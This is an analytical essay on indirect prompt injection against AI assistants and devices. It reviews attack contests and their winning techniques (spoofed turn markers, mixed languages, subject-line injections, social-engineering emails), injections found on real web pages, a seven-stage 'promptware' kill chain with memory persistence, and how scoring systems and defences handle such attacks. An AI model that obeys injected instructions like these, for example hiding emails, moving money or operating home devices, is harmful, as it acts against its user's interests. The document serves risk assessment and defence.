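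A patient attacker needs only one email to work, so besides the success rate per email, the organisers measured the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the profit-forecast task with GPT-4o-mini, 60 per cent of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32 per cent beat the LLM judge and 17 per cent beat all the defences together. Across all four tasks, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judge, though the numbers varied enormously from team to team.

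For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. A leaderboard for the two-email task lists 23 teams that beat the classifier when the assistant ran on Phi-3, and six when it ran on GPT-4o-mini. No team beat all the defences combined with GPT-4o-mini on either of that phase's tasks. The organisers changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

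The combination also flags harmless emails. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 ordinary office emails, 10 per cent were wrongly flagged by at least one detector, and few people would keep using an assistant that withheld that many.

### How much skill the successful teams had

The prize-winners who co-authored the paper include employees of the security companies Trend Micro and SK Shieldus. The top teams often imitated the hidden markers that signal the start of a user's message to a model, and they combined several languages or disguised individual characters. They also used the subject line to make the search find their email, or put the injection in the subject line and kept the body looking normal.

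One successful email contained nothing technical. It read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent immediately and offered pizza and beer in return. Anyone who has worked in an office could have written it, although most people wouldn't have known that it would work. Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini usually required an email that seemed to fit the user's task.

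Future attackers may need less skill than the participants did, because Microsoft published the whole collection for defenders to study. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from it on other models, and they worked 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 per cent on GPT-5 mini and 23 per cent on GPT-5. The researchers also had a language model rewrite successful attacks to delete calendar entries instead, and 45 per cent of the new versions worked on GPT-4o.

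The researchers then summarised the winning techniques and asked GPT-5.4 to write 500 new emails from the summary. Without any feedback or revision, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. To succeed, an email only had to make the model call the email tool, and the test used none of the contest's detectors, so the emails would have done worse in the contest. Even so, ten successes may be enough for an attacker who can send 500 machine-written emails.

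### Concealed attacks on thirteen models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest in late 2025 that tested more models and a wider range of tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for 40,000 dollars in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

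The simulated agents worked in settings such as online shopping, healthcare, software development and home automation. In most scenarios, the participant had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final reply. In one, the goal was to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. One of the published attacks was meant to open a garage door.

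Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures are useful mainly as evidence about the attackers.

A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks that differed by only a few words. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote one of the next three largest groups.

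Other people can benefit from that skill by adapting a finished template, but only if its author was skilled enough. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan has withheld most of the successful attacks and published only 95, all of which beat Qwen but failed on every closed model.

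### What volunteers with free attempts can show

A successful entry in an attack contest proves that an attack exists. If hundreds of volunteers attack a model for weeks and all fail, that is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail too. Contest success rates are harder to apply to a real home, because they depend on who entered and which models they chose to attack. They also don't measure how many people would try without a prize, or with a risk of arrest.

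Gray Swan's participants could also see the whole conversation before their text entered it, and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know this much, and describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who has several turns might do better.

An attacker could plausibly make 506 free attempts, because anyone can open an account with the same commercial assistant and rehearse on it, as the researchers who attacked Gemini did. Testing emails only on a victim who asked about new messages once a day would take about 17 months. Rehearsal costs much more if the attacker first has to buy a humanoid robot.

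An attack that worked in testing may still fail when it is used. When the organisers of the Gray Swan contest reran successful attacks on the same models, many no longer worked.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also organised a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack agents in software that companies sell, which removes one of the artificial conditions. Reflection, an AI company that co-sponsors the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

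### Instructions planted on web pages

Contest participants are invited to attack. To find people who plant instructions uninvited, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. The team first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most of these initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The team then used Gemini to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and finally checked the results by hand.

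Many of the genuine examples were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an AI assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or add context to a summary. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but these attempts were crude, and Google thought the deletion command was unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

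The number of malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published more real-world examples the same week.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections that its own monitoring had found, and described twelve cases in detail. In one, hidden text instructed an AI agent to send 5,000 dollars to a PayPal account. In another, the author of a personal website told AI recruiters to rate him as extremely qualified. An injection on a third site requested the word "cabbage" five million times. The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount, and its owner hid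 24 injections in it, apparently to get the advertisement past an AI reviewer.

The Unit 42 researchers conclude that attackers are now actively using the technique as a weapon, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The most common aim, at 28.6 per cent, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Data destruction came second at 14.2 per cent, but the researchers classify cases by what the attacker wanted, so a line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would carry it out. They know of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one on the glasses page fooled a working ad reviewer.

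These pages suggest that natural language has brought in new people who would be unlikely to attack a chip's power supply, such as a spa owner who wants better reviews or a job applicant with a personal website. Unit 42 found that 85.2 per cent of the injections relied on social engineering, such as claiming authority or presenting the request as a test, and that the largest share was ordinary visible text. The injections took little skill to write, which may also be why there is little evidence that they worked.

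None of the twelve cases involved an attempt to operate a device. This is only weak evidence that nobody is trying, because someone who wants to open a particular person's windows would send an email or an invitation, which a scan of public websites would not find. Google's scan also missed most social media and any injection with unfamiliar wording.

### The promptware kill chain

The attacks that researchers have demonstrated are much more sophisticated than those on these web pages. Brodt and colleagues argue that many of them now resemble malware, and use the term *promptware* for prompts designed to behave this way. They divide an attack into seven stages and apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from adding up their case-by-case table.

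| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak or similar trick overcomes a restriction | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model find out which files, tools and services it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain in stored material or the assistant's memory and can take effect again | 17 |
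| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data, a payment or an open window | 36 |

The calendar attack on Gemini covered five of the seven stages, all except reconnaissance and command and control, and no case covered more. Attackers can skip stages, and some need very few.

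Command and control makes the biggest difference to what an attacker can do, because it lets the attacker keep changing instructions that would otherwise be fixed. In October 2024 a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it check a public web page for new instructions. The only other example, from January 2026, made Microsoft's Copilot fetch new prompts from the attacker's server during a session. In several other cases, researchers used an injection to run ordinary malware and controlled the target remotely through that malware.

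Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the number of attacks with four or more stages. They report at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but their summary table adds up to 22. The figure of 15 matches the number of attacks from 2025 and 2026 alone. Another seven date from 2024, and none from 2023.

This growth is mostly in what researchers have demonstrated. Assistants also gained more tools and permissions over the same period, which gave researchers more to attack. Some of the stages are also easy to reach. For example, an email counts as persistent because it stays in the inbox, where the assistant may read it again.

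There is much less evidence of losses. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial impact to November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over 47,000 dollars in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public game in which players were supposed to try this, so it's a poor example of crime. The winner also addressed the agent directly and didn't have to get a message past an unsuspecting owner.

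The kill chain is mainly useful for planning defences. A later article by the same researchers argues that, because current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, designers should assume an injection will get in and concentrate on stopping the later stages. For a home assistant, that could mean preventing outside text from changing its memory.

### AI help with conventional attacks

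A criminal who wants money or control of a device may not need to attack a language model. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) describes an attacker who used language models as assistants in an otherwise conventional campaign. The attacker broke into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries in about five weeks.

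The attacker, probably one person or a small group, searched the internet for firewall login pages that owners had left exposed, then tried common passwords on those that required only a password. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The configuration files contained more passwords and the layout of the network behind each firewall. The attacker used these to get into several organisations' networks and target their backup servers, a common step before demanding a ransom.

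Amazon's researchers could see how the attacker worked from plans, victims' data and source code left on an unprotected server. The attacker had used at least two commercial language models to write attack plans and software. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to get further in. Amazon estimates that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

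The same files show that the attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the plan or fix an exploit that didn't run, and usually moved on when a target was up to date and well configured. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) describes the attacker as low-skilled, while Amazon rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The models let this person attack a great many targets, but only in simple ways.

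A firewall is not an AI-connected device, but many cameras, speakers and robots also have network logins and passwords. Someone with a language model could look for exposed ones in the same way. That possibility weakens the argument that attacks in ordinary language are special because they require little expertise. Language models can write injections, as the 500 generated emails showed, as well as programs that try passwords on thousands of machines.

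The advantage in reach is harder to remove. AWS recommends that owners take login pages off the internet, choose strong passwords and require a second form of identification. Those measures would probably have made the attacker in its report move on to another target, but they don't stop a stranger from writing to an assistant that reads its owner's email.

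## The cases compared: position, skill, cost per victim and harm

Attacking someone's assistant by writing to it is easier than glitching the computer in their car, but how much easier depends on the measure. The six-factor scale that Nassi and colleagues built for Gemini is one way to compare all the devices, and the comparison also shows some weaknesses in the scale.

### Six attacks on one scale

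The table scores one attack on each kind of device from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest). The scores are for an attacker who has read the published research and wants to affect somebody else's device. Nassi and colleagues gave the scores in the last row. The others are new estimates based on the published details, and another analyst could reasonably move many of them by a point.

| Attack | Equipment | Expertise | Window of opportunity | Knowledge | Preparation | Victim's part | Total |
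|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitching the Autopilot computer in someone's car (estimate) | 1: soldering tools and a custom circuit | 1: doctoral-level hardware skills | 0: hours alone with the car | 3: published, or measurable on a bought board | 0: several months | 3: none | 8 |
| GPUHammer (estimate) | 2: an account on a GPU server | 1: specialist knowledge of memory | 1: victim on the same card, with error correction off | 0: how the victim's software reserves memory | 2: up to five days of hammering | 2: loads the model as usual | 8 |
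| Laser aimed at a speaker (estimate) | 1: laser, current driver, amplifier and lens | 2: degree-level electronics | 2: curtains open | 3: speaker visible from outside | 2: a few days to build and aim | 3: none | 13 |
| Written sign for a robot car (estimate) | 3: laptop, printer and paid access to a model | 2: able to run published code | 2: whenever the car passes | 0: the car's model and system prompt | 2: a few days of tests | 3: none | 12 |
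| UniPwn, over Bluetooth (estimate) | 3: laptop | 2: able to adapt a published attack | 2: robot on and in range | 3: keys are public | 3: under a day | 3: none | 16 |
| Calendar invitation (Nassi and colleagues) | 3: laptop | 2: computing graduate | 3: any time | 2: email address | 3: under a day | 2: asks about events | 15 |

UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack, scores as slightly easier than the invitation on this scale. In one sense that is right, because the invitation has no effect until someone asks about meetings, while a Unitree robot runs the attacker's command without such a wait. But the scale has no factor for position. UniPwn requires the attacker to be within tens of metres of a robot that few people own, whereas an attacker can send the invitation from another continent.

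The Autopilot attack scores higher if the attacker owns the car. An owner can work on the car at any time, which raises the window-of-opportunity score from 0 to 3 and the total to 11. That moves the attack from "moderately likely" to "likely", though it is no more dangerous to other drivers.

### What an average hides

An attack that is possible only once a year but otherwise effortless has an average score of 2.5, the same as the calendar invitation, which an attacker can send at any time.

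Averaging lets an easy factor make up for a hard one. An attacker without the necessary skill doesn't gain it because the equipment is cheap. If $A_i$ is the set of people who can meet requirement $i$, the number who can meet all six is

$$|A_1\cap A_2\cap\dots\cap A_6|\;\le\;\min_i |A_i|.$$

The hardest requirement therefore limits the number of possible attackers, however easy the other five are. This suggests ranking attacks by their lowest score.

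| Attack | Average | Lowest factor |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 2.67 | 2 |
| Calendar invitation | 2.50 | 2 |
| Invented once-a-year attack | 2.50 | 0 |
| Laser | 2.17 | 1 |
| Written sign | 2.00 | 0 |
| Autopilot glitch | 1.33 | 0 |
| GPUHammer | 1.33 | 0 |

UniPwn and the invitation now tie for first place, and the laser still ranks above the written sign. The main change is that the sign drops to the same level as the two hardware attacks, because the attacker needs to know the car's system prompt to write it.

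The lowest-factor rule depends heavily on one debatable score. If the car's system prompt has leaked, the sign's knowledge score rises to 3, its total rises to 15 and its lowest factor becomes 2, the same as the invitation's. That leak moves the sign from joint last to joint first under the lowest-factor rule, but raises its average only from 2.0 to 2.5.

Using the lowest factor as the score also treats all zeros alike. An attacker who lacks a necessary piece of inside knowledge is stopped completely, whereas one who needs a rare opportunity may only have to wait. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is may not even have to wait. If each of 1,000 homes is vulnerable on one random day a year, about 2.7 of them are vulnerable on an average day. The average score of 2.5 is arguably the better description for that attacker, while the zero is better for someone who wants to get into one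 particular house.

A more basic problem with the arithmetic is that the scores from 0 to 3 rank each factor's levels without measuring the distance between them. Going from a layperson to a computing graduate takes years of study, and going from a day's preparation to a week's takes six days, yet each changes the score by one point. For this reason, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns in its scoring system for AI agents against averaging the final scores of different flaws. The same problem arises when Nassi and colleagues average six factors within one attack. The six separate scores are more informative than either way of combining them, as long as somebody also records the attacker's position.

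### Where CVSS puts a road sign

CVSS does record position, and it works well for the three conventional attacks.

| Attack | Closest attack vector | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot glitch | Physical | Well: the attacker solders wires to the board |
| GPUHammer | Local | Well: the attacker runs a program on the machine |
| UniPwn | Adjacent | Well: Bluetooth is one of FIRST's own examples |
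| Laser | Local, by elimination | Badly: the attacker may be 75 metres away with no account on the speaker |
| Written sign | Local, by elimination | Badly: the attacker touches neither the car nor its network |
| Calendar invitation | Network or local | Depends on whether Calendar and Gemini count as one system |

None of the four attack vector values fits the sign. "Physical" is wrong because the attacker never handles the car. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), analysts should use "network" and "adjacent" only for flaws tied to the network stack, and the sign doesn't involve one. "Local" doesn't fit either, because a person holding a placard by the road can't read, write or run anything on the car's system.

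The closest analogy to the placard is a malicious document, which counts as local even if the sender is far away. The placard is a little like a document that the car opens with its camera. An analyst who accepts this comparison would also rate the placard as local, the same value given to an attack typed at a computer's keyboard.

The invitation's attack vector is hard to classify for a different reason. In an example from FIRST, a browser downloads a malicious office file and hands it to a separate word processor. The vector is local if the flaw is in the word processor and network if it is in the browser. Google Calendar receives the invitation and Gemini reads it, so the classification depends on whether the analyst treats them as two programs or one service, even though the attacker does the same thing in either case.

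Choosing the wrong value may make very little difference to the score. FIRST gives 8.5 to a flaw that lets someone with an ordinary local account take over the system. OWASP gives 8.7 to a flaw that an attacker can exploit across the internet, with the same values on every other metric. In another of FIRST's examples, moving a flaw from network to adjacent lowers its score from 5.1 to 4.9. In both pairs, a large difference in who could attempt the attack changes the score by 0.2 points out of 10.

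This is partly by design. FIRST says that the basic score measures how severe a flaw is and that nobody should assess risk with that score alone. Users can lower the score with information about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or about the device's network. FIRST also lets industries add their own metrics in a separate group, as long as they don't change the existing definitions. A group for devices with cameras or microphones could record whether the attacker has to be within sight or earshot.

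### Official guidance on prompt injection

FIRST's guide has no section on AI models, and other organisations have proposed their own ways to score prompt injection. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version of OWASP's system on 19 March. It starts from the CVSS score $B$ and adds to it for features that let an AI agent do more damage:

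$$\text{AIVSS}=\Big(B+(10-B)\cdot\frac{S}{10}\cdot T\Big)\cdot M.$$

The analyst scores ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, and $S$ is the sum of the scores. The features include the breadth of the agent's tools and how far ordinary language controls what it does. An agent that accepts only structured input scores 0 for language, and one whose prompts directly drive its tools scores 1. The multiplier $T$ is 1 if criminals are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ falls from 1 to 0.67 if the developer has strong, tested defences.

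In OWASP's example, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can generate and run code. The attack vector is "network" because the agent faces the internet. With $B=9.4$, $S=9$, $T=0.97$ and $M=1$, the score is 9.9. Strong defences would reduce it to 6.6, which is rated "medium".

OWASP justifies the small gap between 0.97 and 1 partly by noting that an attacker can reuse a prompt injection without compiling anything. That fits the contest evidence that people can adapt finished templates. But the formula takes its treatment of attacker position from CVSS, so it doesn't help assess an attack that uses a road sign.

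It also changes little with permissions when the starting score is high. Setting the tools feature to 0 in OWASP's example would lower the result from 9.92 to 9.87, and both round to 9.9. A careful analyst would lower $B$ as well, since an agent without tools can do much less harm. When the flaw is minor and most of the score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of focusing on the flaw. For a home assistant, that might mean removing its control of the windows.

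Microsoft classifies prompt injections by what the attacker achieves and what the victim has to do. It rates an injection critical if, without any action by the victim, the attacker can steal the victim's data or perform privileged actions on the victim's behalf. The invitation that opened the windows would not qualify because the owner had to ask about the calendar. Nassi and colleagues put the same attack in their highest risk category, so they treat the need for a routine question as less protection than Microsoft does.

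*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) compares scores for 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other general-purpose schemes. The scores hardly varied between types of attack, and the paper concludes that the schemes don't capture what matters about such attacks. The scores combine assessments from three language models, so some of the uniformity could come from those models.

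### The cost of another victim

None of these scores shows how an attacker's costs grow with the number of victims. A simple model separates the work that an attacker does once from the work for each target:

$$C(n)=F+n\cdot\frac{c}{p}.$$

Here $F$ is the cost of preparation, $c$ the cost of one attempt, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $n$ the number of victims the attacker wants. It makes sense to count both costs in working days, because labour matters more than money in most of these cases.

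For the Autopilot glitch, "several months" might mean 60 working days. This estimate assumes that removing, rewiring and replacing the computer takes another day per car, and that the glitch always works eventually.

For an invitation, the calculation assumes one day of preparation. The success rate is unknown, so the calculation uses the 2 per cent that emails written by GPT-5.4 achieved against GPT-5.2. At that rate, the attacker needs an average of 50 messages for each success. If writing and sending each message by hand takes a minute, 50 messages take 50 minutes, or about 0.1 working days.

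The last column is for an assistant with all the recommended defences, which Nassi and colleagues think would take several months to beat. It assumes 100 working days, deliberately more than for the car, and leaves out the cost of the graphics processors.

| Victims | Glitching cars | Messages, few defences | Messages, strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 days | 1.1 days | 100.1 days |
| 10 | 70 days | 2 days | 101 days |
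| 45 | 105 days | 5.5 days | 104.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1,060 days | 101 days | 200 days |

Against few defences, the message is cheaper from the first victim. Against strong ones, it overtakes the bench attack when

$$n>\frac{100-60}{1-0.1}\approx 44.4,$$

so at the 45th victim. These numbers are rough, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As long as another car costs more than another message, the message becomes cheaper at some point, and strong defences only delay it.

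Repairs can delay it much further. Google took about three months to stop the attack that used phone notifications. If fixes forced an attacker to start again every three months, three years of attacks would require twelve rounds of preparation. At 100 days per round against strong defences, that would be 1,200 days, and the message would overtake the glitch only after about 1,270 victims, assuming Tesla didn't fix the hardware in the meantime. But 100 days per round is probably too high, because Yair reported his new route to the windows about two months after Google had described its defences.

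Sending messages at random is also less efficient than it appears in the table. If only one recipient in a thousand has windows that Gemini can open, the attacker needs 50,000 messages for each success, which would take 104 working days by hand. A script would remove most of that labour, but so many similar messages might alert Google. An invitation takes the least work for someone who already knows that the victim has connected windows, such as a former partner.

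Like natural language, a UniPwn worm, a hijacked server or a stolen copy of a car's model weights could have a low cost per victim, because each could let an attacker reach many devices after one round of preparation. The invitation is unusual because both $F$ and $c$ can be small.

### How much control each attack gives

Let $P$ be the set of actions that the owner has allowed a model to take and $D$ the set of everything the device can do. An injected instruction can directly cause only actions in $P$, while an attacker with root access can cause anything in $D$. If $h(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, then

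$$\max_{a\in P}h(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in D}h(a),$$

because $P$ is part of $D$. The two sides are equal if the model's permissions already include the most harmful action. On the Unitree G1, whose voice agent could run commands as root, one spoken sentence was as good as a break-in.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot glitch | All the software on that computer | Removing the glitching equipment and restarting |
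| GPUHammer | The accuracy of one model | Reloading the model |
| Laser | Any voice command that needs no PIN | Blocking the beam |
| Written sign | The car's next manoeuvre | Passing or removing the sign |
| UniPwn | The whole robot | Probably reinstalling its software |
| Calendar invitation | Appliances that Gemini may operate | Ending the conversation, unless the text reaches stored memory |

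More demanding attacks don't reliably give more control. UniPwn has the highest score in the first table, which makes it the easiest attack, and it gives complete control of the robot. GPUHammer needs a specialist and only ruins a classifier. Control of hardware also doesn't always last. An attacker has to repeat the Autopilot glitch at every start, but keeps any keys and recordings copied in the meantime.

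The amount of control an attacker gains also doesn't reliably predict the harm. Someone with root access to a car's computer might want only to unlock a paid feature. A sign affects a single decision, but it can cause serious harm if that decision is to drive on when a pedestrian is in the way. Nassi and colleagues' impact scale rates a life-threatening outcome as "critical" and turning on a boiler as a "moderate" threat to safety.

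Making an attack easier lets more people try it, but doesn't change the harm each of them could do. If two households use the same assistant with the same calendar settings, a stranger needs the same things to attack either. But if one has connected only its lights and the other its windows, the stranger can do much more harm in the second. Nassi and colleagues recommend that users check the permissions they have given an assistant and decide whether each is worth the risk.

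### Which factor each defence raises

Each defence makes one or two of the attacker's requirements harder to meet, and some reduce the harm without restricting access. The table sorts the main defences by their strongest effect.

| What the defence affects | Examples | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Voltage detectors on chips; microphones that suppress ultrasound and block light | Audible commands; attacks by well-equipped laboratories |
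| Expertise | Classifiers for injected text; training on known attacks; masking a chip's calculations | Copying an attack that gets through |
| Window of opportunity | Error correction, or separate GPUs for each customer; moving a speaker away from the window | Attacks when the owner switches the protection off |
| Knowledge | Unique keys for each device; PINs | Theft of secrets that every unit shares; overheard PINs |
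| Preparation | Limits on PIN guesses; frequent fixes | New attacks between fixes |
| Victim's part | Confirmation outside the conversation | Careless approval |
| Position (not on the scale) | Accepting invitations only from known senders; switching off Bluetooth; checking voices | Attacks by acquaintances, or with a recording of the owner |
| Harm (not access) | Fewer permissions; an independent emergency brake | Anything the device may still do |

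Limiting PIN guesses is a cheap but strong defense. An attacker with unlimited attempts can try every four-digit PIN, but one with only three attempts has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random PIN.

Defences that raise the expertise, knowledge or preparation an attack requires share a weakness, which is that one person can overcome them for everyone else. If somebody published an invitation that got past all the recommended defences, the next attacker could copy it. The attack would go from "unlikely" to "very likely" in a day, until Google fixed the problem.

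An attacker who copies a published text must still be on the victim's list of known senders, or get the victim to press a button on their phone, if a defence requires it. Defences based on position or on the victim's consent can fail, as Google's confirmations did when they took place inside the conversation. But each attacker has to get past them separately for each victim, which raises $c$ as well as $F$.

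Nassi and colleagues also suggest that the assistant show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts, tell the user what it has done, and offer a button to reverse it. They left the countdown out of their defended score because it relies on the user to notice the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort. A reverse button could close the windows again but couldn't undo a car hitting a pedestrian, so a vehicle needs a brake that works before the harm and doesn't depend on the model.
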